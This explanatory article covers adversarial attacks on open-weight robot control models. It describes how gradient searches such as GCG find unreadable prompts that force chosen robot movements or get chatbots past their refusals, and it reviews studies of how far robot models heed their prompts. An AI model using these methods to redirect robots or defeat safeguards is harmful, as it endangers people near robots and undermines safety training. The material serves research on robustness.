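# Unreadable prompts as a way to attack open-weight robot control models

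## What is an open-weight robot control model, and what does its prompt do?

A vision-language-action model, or robot model for short, is a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, called the prompt, and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, each paired with a description of the task. Some robot models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights, the millions or billions of trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker can use these gradients to search for text that disrupts the robot's behaviour, including strings that mean nothing to a person.

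OpenVLA is convenient to analyze because its weights and training code are public. A team from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released it in June 2024. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), poor reproducibility had been a major barrier to research on robot models before then.

### From an instruction to a movement

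When a user gives the robot an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", software inserts it into a fixed question about what the robot should do. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens, which are pieces of text (often part of a word) that the model handles as single units. Each token in the vocabulary of about 32,000 has a number, which identifies one row of a large table. That row, a list of 4,096 numbers, is the token's embedding. From then on, the model works with these lists rather than with letters. Nonsense tokens get embeddings the same way "bowl" does, and no step checks whether the tokens form a sentence.

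The model processes the camera image differently from the text, as *OpenVLA* (2024) describes in detail. Two vision encoders divide the 224-by-224-pixel image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. A small network called the projector converts those lists into the format of the text embeddings. Image and text then go as one sequence into Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each layer of Llama 2 mixes information between positions in the sequence, so the output depends on both the bowl's location in the image and the word "bowl" in the text.

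The robot needs seven numbers: the change in the gripper's position along three axes, the change in its orientation about three axes, and the state of the gripper. Llama 2 can only output tokens, so the OpenVLA team divided the range of each number into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. At every control step, the model outputs seven of these tokens, one per number (*SCALE*, 2026), and software converts them into a movement.

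The range runs from -1 to 1 after scaling, according to *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026), so the width of one bin is

$$\frac{1-(-1)}{256} \approx 0.008.$$

A value of 0.300 falls in the bin from about 0.297 to 0.305, and the robot receives the middle of it, 0.301. The size of a bin in millimetres depends on the robot, because -1 and 1 stand for the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. If these were movements of 2 cm per step in opposite directions, one bin would be about 0.16 mm. An error of one bin is therefore negligible, but an error of 200 bins can turn 0.8 into roughly -0.76 and send the arm the other way. The model is trained with the ordinary next-token objective of language models, which does not take into account how far a wrong token's bin is from the correct one.

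The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the whole computation starts again, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. OpenVLA keeps no memory between steps. Its input each time is a single image and the instruction, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes it. In symbols,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid v_t,\, l\,),$$

where $v_t$ is the image at step $t$, $l$ the instruction, $a_t$ the movement and $\theta$ the weights. The image carries a time index and the instruction does not. Over a task of 20 seconds the model processes about 120 different images and the same sentence 120 times.

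This cycle, in which each movement changes the next image and so the next movement, is called a closed loop. It helps the model correct accidental errors. If the arm drifts to the left, the next image shows the drift and the model can steer back. The loop doesn't correct the text, so a bad string is present at every step and distorts every new movement, including those that would have corrected earlier errors. The loop also makes the attack harder in one way, because the string has to keep working as the image changes, and some of those images arise only because the attack has already moved the arm.

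### Compressed tokens, regression and flow matching

Generating one token per number is slow, and the delay grows with the number of joints to control (Li, Yin and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). Developers have found several ways to avoid this delay.

One approach still outputs tokens but compresses the movements so that each token covers more. π0-FAST, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a tokenizer that rewrites a series of upcoming movements as a sum of waves (a discrete cosine transform). Smooth motion needs only a few of these waves. A second step, byte-pair encoding, merges frequent combinations into single tokens. The number of tokens then varies from one stretch of movement to the next, and the vocabulary has 2,048 entries instead of 256. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) credits the method with faster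 training and operation.

Other models don't use action tokens. Some use regression, in which a small network on top of the language model outputs the movement as real numbers in a single pass. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster retrained version of OpenVLA, works this way.

Flow matching is the method of π0, which *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) describes as a vision-language model with a flow-matching part attached, and of NVIDIA's GR00T models. The model card NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7* explains the procedure. During training, software blends a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

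$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the velocity $a - \varepsilon$, the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. In operation the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted velocity for a few steps until it arrives at a movement. The image and text embeddings steer the prediction throughout.

The output method changes what an attacker aims for, but the prompt enters through the same tokenizer and embedding table in either case. With binned tokens, the attacker can pick the exact token that the model should emit, much as one would try to force a chatbot to begin its answer with a chosen word. Regression and flow matching have no such token, so the attacker has to push a list of real numbers towards chosen values (with flow matching, under varying random noise).

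Many models also predict several movements at once, called an action chunk. From a single observation, the model outputs the sequence $a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}$, which makes motion smoother and replanning less frequent. *SmolVLA HSR V1*, a version of a small open model adapted to a mobile robot, predicts 50 steps at a time. If the robot takes 50 commands a second and executes the whole chunk, each pass through the model produces one second of movement. With chunking, the model processes the prompt less often, but each pass determines more of the arm's movement before a new camera image can affect it.

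### No way to refuse

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request in words because its developers trained it to do so. The robot models in the attack experiments have no equivalent response. OpenVLA was scored only on action tokens during training. The model card for π0.5, Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, lists continuous actions as the only output. The original π0.5 could also predict the next subtask, but Physical Intelligence did not release that component. GR00T-H-N1.7, a version of GR00T for surgical robots, outputs only movements.

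Such a model could in principle output zeros and hold the robot still. But its training data are demonstrations of robots carrying out instructions, so it has had little chance to learn to hold still when given a bad one. This probably makes it easier to attack than a chatbot, because the attacker's string only has to change the numbers the model outputs and doesn't have to overcome a trained refusal.

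Some robots instead use a language model to write a plan that separate controllers carry out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person says "clean the kitchen" and a language model breaks the goal into a sequence of steps. A translation module turns the steps into function calls or motor commands, and the hardware executes them. The planner can refuse in words, although Huang and colleagues note cases in which it refused and still produced the executable plan. Strings found by gradient search often fail against planners because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist, so nothing runs. A robot control model's output has no syntax to get wrong, so the arm's controller can try to follow whatever seven numbers the model produces. A person or a filter can also inspect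 a written plan before anything moves, which is much harder to do with a stream of gripper displacements.

Robots increasingly combine the two designs. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) writes for NVIDIA that AI agents can call the company's new GR00T 2 model to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. In such a system, the prompt may come from another program without anyone seeing it.

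### Which models anyone can download

Open weights are common in robotics, but the newest models do not always have them. The weights of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are public. Physical Intelligence's public repository, *openpi*, holds π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, with base versions trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Since October 2026, the company has offered its latest models through a hosted service, announced in its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload data, adapt a model and run it on the company's infrastructure, so outsiders do not get access to gradients.

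NVIDIA has published the weights of GR00T 1.7, a model for humanoid robots with 3 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to 易's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 and planned to release its weights and code in December. GR00T 2 is a "world action model", which predicts future camera images together with the movements. Two days after NVIDIA's presentation, the video-generation company Runway released a model of the same type with open weights, announced in *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026). Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, while the base version of SmolVLA, which Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues designed to be cheap to run (*SmolVLA*, 2025), has 450 million. The research institute Ai2 has been the most open of these developers. It announced its model in *MolmoAct 2* (2026) on 5 May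 and released the full code and every training dataset later that month.

Open-weight models have reached trials on industrial hardware, but there is little public evidence of routine unsupervised work. Download counts are high, with more than 400,000 for MolmoAct 2 files within weeks, but they are weak evidence of how many robots run the models. The clearest commercial example, an autonomous wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah, uses a Physical Intelligence model, but most of the applications the company shows ran on its hosted service rather than on downloaded weights. According to Docca, Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to factory automation for server manufacturing, Nexuni is testing it on laundry and Siemens is evaluating it. Runway's partners have run Praxis-1 on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. NVIDIA (2026) advertises GR00T 1.7 as ready for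 material handling, packaging and inspection, which is a sales claim about what the licence permits. The company rules out clinical use for its surgical version.

A working robot also seldom runs the published weights unchanged. Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of these models, lists 328 adapted versions of its π0.5 base model. Adaptation can leave some parts unchanged, though. In NVIDIA's walkthrough for GR00T 1.7, developers retrain the vision and action parts but freeze the language model, so the component that processes the prompt stays identical to the public copy. Experiments are needed to determine whether a string found on the public model still works on the adapted one.

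### Access, goals and scores

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and watch what the robot does. Huang and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include the robot's full programming interface and system parameters. They call it the least practical case because it usually implies an insider or a leak. Open weights give an attacker the model's parameters without either, but the rest of the robot's details, including its adapted weights, speed limits and safety hardware, stay hidden. Huang and colleagues call such partial knowledge gray-box.

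An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails at its task in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the robot does what the attacker chose, which might be a particular movement or a different task. If the robot's task is to put a bowl on a plate, making it miss the plate is much easier than making it put the bowl in a drawer.

Researchers run most of these experiments in LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tabletop manipulation tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where the objects are, the Object suite varies which object the robot must pick up, the Goal suite varies what it must do, and the Long suite combines several steps. "Put the bowl on the plate" comes from the Goal suite, where every task starts from the same table with the same objects, so the text alone distinguishes one task from another. The simulator checks whether the objects end up where they should.

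The failure rate is the share of runs in which the robot does not complete the original task. It includes runs that would have failed anyway, which can make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 runs with the normal instruction and 20 of 100 with the attack string. The failure rate rises from 20% to 80%, so the attack added 60 percentage points. If every run that would have failed with the normal instruction also failed under attack, then the attack caused 60 of the 80 otherwise successful runs to fail, or 75%.

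The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attack meets its stated goal, which differs between papers. The goal may be to make the model emit a chosen token at one moment, to make the task fail, or to make the robot complete the attacker's task from start to finish. These outcomes are so different that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the goal.

### Trigger words, near-normal prompts and unreadable prompts

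These attacks differ in where the text gets its effect. A trigger word gets its effect during training, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that the model responds to the word with a behaviour the attacker chose. The word can be ordinary, and it doesn't cause that behaviour in a clean copy of the model.

A near-normal prompt is an ordinary instruction with a few characters or words changed, such as a misspelt "bowl" or a different verb, that a person would still read as the original. It works on an untampered model, and it helps the attacker because an operator who glances at the command may see nothing wrong.

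An unreadable prompt is a string, found by a search, that means nothing to a person but changes what the model does. The attacker can replace the instruction with it or add it to the end. Because the string need not resemble language, the search can draw on almost the whole vocabulary. To show that the search achieved anything, an experiment has to compare the string with random gibberish of similar length that nobody has optimised. If the robot fails just as often on the random gibberish, the failures show only that it needs a sensible instruction.

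## How are prompts that people cannot read found, and why do they work?

Researchers worked out how to search for unreadable prompts on language models years before anyone tried it on a robot. The search is difficult because text comes in whole tokens. An attacker using an image can change each pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but no token lies halfway between "bowl" and "plate". Trying every string is also infeasible, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{45}$ strings. The successful methods use the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, then test those.

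### From flipped letters to GCG

Using the gradient to guess the effect of a change goes back to *HotFlip* (2017), in which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues changed single letters in news stories to make a classifier mistake the topic. They ran the classifier once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient, then used it to estimate the effect of every possible change, which avoided running the classifier once for each. In a story about the mood in Soweto on its 100th birthday, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

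A change like that works on one text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that would work in front of any text, and found them by averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The team called these strings triggers, but they are not backdoor triggers, because nobody had tampered with the classifier's training.

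*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a search to write prompts for testing what a language model had already learned, not for attacking it. The test gives the model a text with a blank and checks which words the model predicts there. The result depends heavily on the wording around the blank, so the search chose that wording. For film reviews, it put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With that string, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a sentence the researchers had written. For the smaller model BERT, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. These results show that a string can be meaningless to a reader and still work well as a prompt, but not that nonsense beats the best possible English, because the handwritten sentence was a single reasonable guess.

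At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the string, shortlists replacements for it and tests them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) shortlists replacements for every position and tests a random sample from all the shortlists. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to break chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. With the same number of tests per step, GCG made the chatbot Vicuna-7B produce 88 of 100 given harmful sentences word for word, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25. Two other search methods succeeded on none.

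### One step of the search

GCG needs a number that measures how far the model is from the output the attacker wants. For a prompt $x$ and a desired output $y$ of $H$ tokens, this number, the loss, is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce $y$, and about 4.6 if it has a 1% chance of producing $y$.

1. The attacker starts from a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks, and marks the positions that the search may change.
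2. A program runs the model on the prompt, computes the loss and works backwards to get the gradient at each marked position.
3. For each position, it estimates how the loss would change with every other token in the vocabulary, and shortlists the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated fall.
4. It draws $B$ swaps at random from all the shortlists, runs the model on each of the $B$ resulting prompts and computes their real losses.
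5. It adopts the prompt with the lowest real loss and goes back to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is the part inherited from HotFlip. If the current token has the embedding $e$, the candidate has the embedding $e'$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $e$, then

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)\cdot g.$$

Wallace and colleagues give the formula in this form. GCG ranks candidates by $e' \cdot g$ alone. This produces the same shortlist because $e \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate at a given position.

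Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the current embedding be $(1, 0)$ and the gradient $(0.5, -1)$. For a candidate at $(0, 1)$, the difference is $(-1, 1)$ and the predicted change in the loss is

$$(-1)(0.5) + (1)(-1) = -1.5,$$

which looks like a good swap. For a candidate at $(2, 0)$ the difference is $(1, 0)$ and the predicted change is $+0.5$, so that swap should make things worse.

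These predictions treat the loss as a straight slope. That is accurate very close to the current embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away. Suppose the loss really changes by $0.5(u-1) - w + 2w^2$ for a token at $(u, w)$. This curve has exactly the gradient $(0.5, -1)$ at the starting point, but it bends upwards as $w$ grows:

| Candidate embedding | Predicted change | Real change |
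|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| (2, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A program that used only the estimate would choose $(0, 1)$ and raise the loss. GCG runs the model on several shortlisted candidates, so it can find that the swap predicted to be second best is the best one. The gradient is still useful because a ten-token string allows about 320,000 single swaps, and the shortlist lets the attacker skip running the model on nearly all of them.

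The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best swap available at each step without planning ahead. In the published algorithm, it takes the best of the $B$ prompts even if the current prompt was better, which may help it escape some dead ends. It is not guaranteed to find the best string, or any string that works.

### Evil twins

GCG can aim at any output whose probability the model can compute, and the output need not be harmful. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used it to look for garbled strings that have the same effect as a given readable prompt. They measured sameness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that the two prompts produce. For a readable prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$,

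$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\big],$$

where $a$ is an answer that the model writes in response to $p^*$. The divergence is 0 only if the model would answer both prompts in exactly the same way, with the same probabilities. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. What remains is to collect some answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to the readable prompt and find the string under which they are most probable:

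$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid p).$$

Statisticians call this a maximum-likelihood problem. The attacker needs only the answers, and not the original prompt.

Melamed and colleagues did this for 100 instructions, using 100 answers from Vicuna-7B to each. They also gave GPT-4 the same answers and asked it to guess the prompt. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess on 54% of the instructions, roughly a tie. When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, its prompt was closer on 92%.

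One of the instructions was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 reconstructed it as "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a sensible paraphrase with a divergence of 16.3. GCG produced a jumble of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer to the original instruction is about 80 times less probable after the jumble than after the instruction itself, and about 12 million times less probable after the paraphrase.

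However, the twins often contain some readable English. The jumble about stars still includes "of stars", and the twin of a request about a car-sharing platform keeps the phrase "data model for a driver on a" intact. These phrases come from GPT-4's guess, which the search starts from. They may partly explain why many twins found on Vicuna also work on models that weren't used in the search, since a string with part of an English request in it should transfer better than pure noise. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 71 from Vicuna, 62 from GPT-4 itself, and only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

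When Melamed and colleagues penalised improbable text, the search returned more fluent prompts, but the string found without the penalty matched the original prompt more closely on 70% of the instructions. Removing some 15,000 tokens that are rare in English made the strings look tidier but did not significantly improve the match.

### Aiming at a movement

Jones and others applied GCG to OpenVLA in June 2025. They optimised text to make the model output a chosen low-level movement and keep doing so over many steps, according to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026).

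The loss hardly has to change, because OpenVLA's movements are tokens too. With an image $v$ and a desired movement of seven action tokens $a^*_1, \dots, a^*_7$, it can be written as

$$L(x; v) = -\sum_{j=1}^{7} \log p(a^*_j \mid v,\, x,\, a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{j-1}).$$

The attacker seeks a different kind of output from a robot model than from a chatbot. Against chatbots, Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and relied on the model to continue once it had started to comply. That target is meant to get past refusals, and robot models of this kind do not refuse. The seven tokens are also the whole command for that moment, so the attacker specifies the entire output and can check immediately whether the model produced it. The drawback is that the command lasts only a fraction of a second. The robot model then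 computes its next movement from a new picture, so the attacker cannot rely on it to continue the way a chatbot tends to.

The form of the output also affects how well the loss guides the search. With binned tokens, the loss doesn't depend on how far a wrong bin is from the right one, just as in training. If the attacker wants bin 200 and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss for that token is 4.6 whether the remaining 99% is on bin 199 or on bin 3. A search can therefore get close to the intended movement without the loss falling. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants one exact token, since a nearby bin is no use to them.

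With a regression model, the attacker can use the squared distance between the predicted and desired movements, so a candidate swap scores better if it brings the two closer. With flow matching, the attacker would have to average over many draws of the starting noise, and each draw takes several passes through the network. Testing each swap therefore takes more computation and gives a less reliable result.

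The compressed tokens of π0-FAST are probably the most awkward case, because different token sequences can describe nearly the same motion, but the loss rewards only the sequence the attacker specified. When Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ran the Jones attack on three models in *AttackVLA*, it averaged 79% success on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and 0% on π0-FAST. These results fit the idea that the loss gives a poor signal, but SpatialVLA, like OpenVLA, divides movements into bins, so the output format can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also could not apply two attacks that use altered images to π0-FAST, because those attacks require binned actions.

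### One string for many images

A string that works on one camera image may fail on the next. The obvious remedy is to collect a set of images $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and minimise the total loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x; v_i).$$

This method also produced universal triggers, but with film reviews instead of images. Zou and colleagues did something similar with requests to a chatbot, adding each new request only after the string worked on all the earlier ones.

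This remedy has a flaw on a robot, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues explain. The images in the set usually come from a recording of the robot working normally, but a successful string moves the arm to places that no recorded image shows. So the string's score on the recording is a poor predictor of what the model will do there, and the images the model will see change whenever the search changes the string. To deal with this, Puthumanaillam and colleagues run candidate prompts on the robot or in a simulator during the search. An attacker with only the downloaded weights and no simulator has to hope that the string also works on images outside the set.

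Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, tried to make strings hold up better by looking for the hardest images. They worked with models that answer questions about photographs. Their objective has two parts that pull against each other:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\delta} \; L(x;\, v + \delta)\Big].$$

The two parts alternate. The inner part alters the image by $\delta$ to make the current string fail, and the outer part then changes the string so that it works even on the altered image.

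GhostPrompt also replaces GCG's swaps with gradual changes to a blend of tokens at each position. Each position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, such as 30% for one and 5% for another, and its embedding is the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Because the weights vary smoothly, the program can adjust all positions at once by following the gradient. At the end, it picks the token with the greatest weight at each position. Random noise during the search (a technique called Gumbel-Softmax) pushes the blends towards single tokens, so this last step changes the embeddings less. Zeng and colleagues report that their method takes about 70% less time than the other gradient-based attacks they tested.

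The target reply "I'm sorry" shows the effect best, since few questions about a photograph would draw it by themselves. On everyday photographs, GhostPrompt's string produced this reply in 62% of cases with the model MiniGPT-4, against 43% for GCG optimised over several images. With LLaVA-1.5, the figures were only 32% and 28%. Using more images alone didn't close the gap. When Zeng and colleagues optimised a string over 1,000 images without the adversarial step, its success rose quickly and then levelled off well below GhostPrompt's. Both methods reached most of their maximum success rate with twenty images.

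These models are older. GhostPrompt also changes pixels to suit its search, whereas a robot's camera image changes because the arm and the objects have moved. The LLaVA result suggests that some models' output depends so strongly on the image that a single string usually fails.

### Why nonsense can steer a model

GCG finds unreadable prompts partly because there are so many more of them. Nearly all of the $10^{45}$ ten-token strings are gibberish, and GCG's loss does not reward readability. If even a tiny share of the gibberish strings produce the desired output, they will far outnumber the readable ones that do. This does not explain why a model trained on human text responds to them in such a definite way.

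*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) recorded which internal units different prompts activated in two language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, as they completed facts such as the continent an island belongs to. Machine-made prompts from AutoPrompt produced more correct answers than human-written ones (46% against 29% in the larger model). Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was also about 75 times higher in that model. Prompts of the same kind shared many active units, with overlaps of 33 to 66 on a scale of 100. Human and machine-made prompts shared far fewer, with overlaps between kinds ranging from 13 to 26. A simple classifier could tell the kinds apart using the activity in any layer.

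Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models acquire separate pathways for unnatural text as a side effect of training. Training does seem necessary, since AutoPrompt found almost nothing that worked on models with random weights. But different inputs should activate somewhat different units anyway, and the human prompts for each fact were close paraphrases, which increases the overlap in the units they activate. The researchers' most striking claim is that machine-made strings activate units that otherwise respond to things like programming terms. For strings made of real tokens, the claim is based on four units in each model, and in the larger model those units also responded to many ordinary words. The overlap between kinds of prompt was also higher in the larger model. The researchers say they describe how the processing differs but don't explain why it leads to the right answer.

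Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) give a more down-to-earth account in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They used GCG to find ten-token strings that make a model continue with a particular sentence, then analysed the parts of those strings. The search tested 256 swaps in each of up to 50 rounds, for a maximum of 12,800 per string. The main analysis covers 208 strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce the target sentence exactly, so it may favour cases that were easy to find.

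They first deleted tokens from each string for as long as the output stayed the same. About 73% of the strings could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average, so roughly a fifth of all tokens had no effect on the output. These tokens are probably there because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. Digits, punctuation and scraps of code made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of those that remained.

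The last token could almost never be removed. It usually leads naturally into the output, as when a string ends in a quotation mark and the output is a quotation from a film review. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this against the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occur there, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the output is about as common as pairs in normal text.

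The team then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens, the fillers, had to be present but could be swapped for hundreds of others, often unrelated in meaning, without changing the output. Others, the keywords, had only a few substitutes, and those tended to be related, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Keywords contribute recognisable meaning. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from a remark about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada.

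The order of the tokens also matters. Shuffling them destroyed the output almost completely, and keeping the last token in place helped only a little, so the strings are more than collections of keywords.

Ordinary sentences behave much like this. When Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned natural text in the same way, they could delete 61% of the tokens on average without changing what the model wrote next, and again the last token had to stay. This is good evidence against the idea that unreadable prompts depend entirely on a special mechanism. The result fits less well with an earlier test by Melamed and colleagues, in which replacing tokens with a marker for unknown text affected garbled prompts more than natural ones. Melamed and colleagues looked for any shift in the probabilities of the answers, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the single most likely continuation stayed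 the same, so a token can easily matter by one measure and be removable by the other. The marker is also an unusual replacement, and a token that can be swapped for hundreds of ordinary tokens without effect may still matter when the marker replaces it.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also report that human experts can pick out the influential tokens. The experts were the paper's four authors, who labelled each token as important or not while looking at the model's output. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, against 15 for the others, so their labels did reflect a real difference between tokens. On a sample of 50 tokens, at least three of the four agreed about 90% of the time (labelling by coin toss would give 62.5%). But it is much easier to recognise "Phoenix" as important after learning that the output concerns Arizona. The test doesn't show that someone could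 read a strange string beforehand and predict its effect, which a robot's operator would have to do.

Only some of this is likely to carry over to robot models. OpenVLA's software places the instruction inside a fixed question, so the attacker's last token is not the last one the model processes before it outputs a movement. The action tokens also replaced the least used tokens in the vocabulary, so the model has no associations from ordinary language between words and action bins. A string that produces a chosen movement must work through associations the model learned in robot training, or through accidents of its weights. Keywords seem most likely to carry over, since the model was trained to connect the names of objects with movements towards those objects.

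Readable prompts can also improve a model's accuracy without giving relevant advice. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent instructions unrelated to the task, such as a persona or a ritual in place of advice on solving equations. The search needed no gradients. A language model wrote 24 candidates, a program rejected any containing task-related words, and the five that scored best served as examples for the next 24, over three rounds. On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, the selected prompts averaged 73% accuracy across seven benchmarks, against 68% for a method that tailors its prompts to the task and 60% for the best standard prompt. On three smaller models, they fell just short of the best ordinary method.

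The team also searched for prompts that would make a model always choose option A without mentioning that option. On a set of hard science questions, these prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92% when it was told outright to pick the first answer. The prompts were still somewhat related to their purpose, because the researchers had asked the model that wrote them for themes of primacy. Disguised prompts did worse than a plain instruction at making Qwen3.5-27B always answer with a prime number, succeeding 15% of the time compared with 66%. Prompts found for one model also worked poorly on others, and Batorski and colleagues do not establish why the prompts work.

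Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish prompts that kept only a little English about the answer format. On the science questions, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy as much as the fluent prompts did, so the format instructions, or just the presence of unusual text, may account for much of that gain. The gibberish was far worse at forcing the model to choose option A, succeeding 57% of the time. Unreadable GCG strings force specific outputs word for word, so the paper's conclusion that steering a model to one specific output requires coherent language is too strong. The gibberish probably did worse because the search tested only about a hundred candidates in total, without gradients, whereas GCG uses the gradient to choose candidates and can test more than a hundred in a single step.

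## Does a robot model heed its prompt at all?

An attacker's string can change what a robot does only if the model uses its prompt to choose movements. Researchers have measured how much models depend on the prompt by replacing the instruction with random gibberish, an empty string or a request for a different task. The dependence varies widely, even within one model. Given gibberish, the same model can complete one task almost every time and fail another almost every time.

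### Nonsense that changes nothing

In one of LIBERO's Object tasks, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced that instruction with random letters, and the arm still followed nearly the same path and grasped the bottle. It also grasped a can of alphabet soup put in the bottle's place, and closed its gripper on empty air when they removed the bottle. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements. The nonsense test is a qualitative observation on one task, though, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

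In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions for ten models. The average success rate fell by 25 percentage points, less than it did for most of the other changes they tried, such as moving the camera. They describe the models as largely insensitive to language, which is too strong for the original OpenVLA. Its success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

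OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed when it was given an empty instruction. When the requested item was changed from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, the robot almost never completed the new task and tended to carry on with the old one. OpenVLA-OFT's steady performance under rewritten instructions therefore seems to come from ignoring the text, at least in scenes like these.

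### When only the text identifies the task

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) separated the influence of the text from that of the scene in 21,350 simulated runs of OpenVLA-OFT. They set up the scene for one task, told the robot to do a different task that was also possible there, and checked which one it completed. They also tested six versions of the instruction, ranging from the full sentence to versions with no usable information, such as gibberish or no text at all.

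In the Object suite, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout is enough to identify the task. The model completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100% of runs, whether the instruction named another object in view or was gibberish.

In the Goal suite, where one scene allows ten tasks, the same type of model followed the text. It completed the requested task in 97% of runs with a full sentence, 74% with only the content words, and 10 to 13% with gibberish or an empty string. Without a usable instruction, the model carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. Always doing the same one of ten tasks succeeds about 10% of the time, so the few successes with gibberish or an empty string did not come from the text. Because of this default, a meaningless instruction does not stop the robot, which may turn on the stove without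 being asked.

Xie and Alanwar ran π0.5 through 5,400 similar runs. On Goal, it behaved much like OpenVLA-OFT, with 97% success for the original instruction and 7 to 12% for gibberish or an empty string. On Object, the text did affect its behavior. When the instruction and the scene conflicted, π0.5 completed the requested task in 28% of runs, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Unreadable instructions reduced its success on Object to 62 to 72%.

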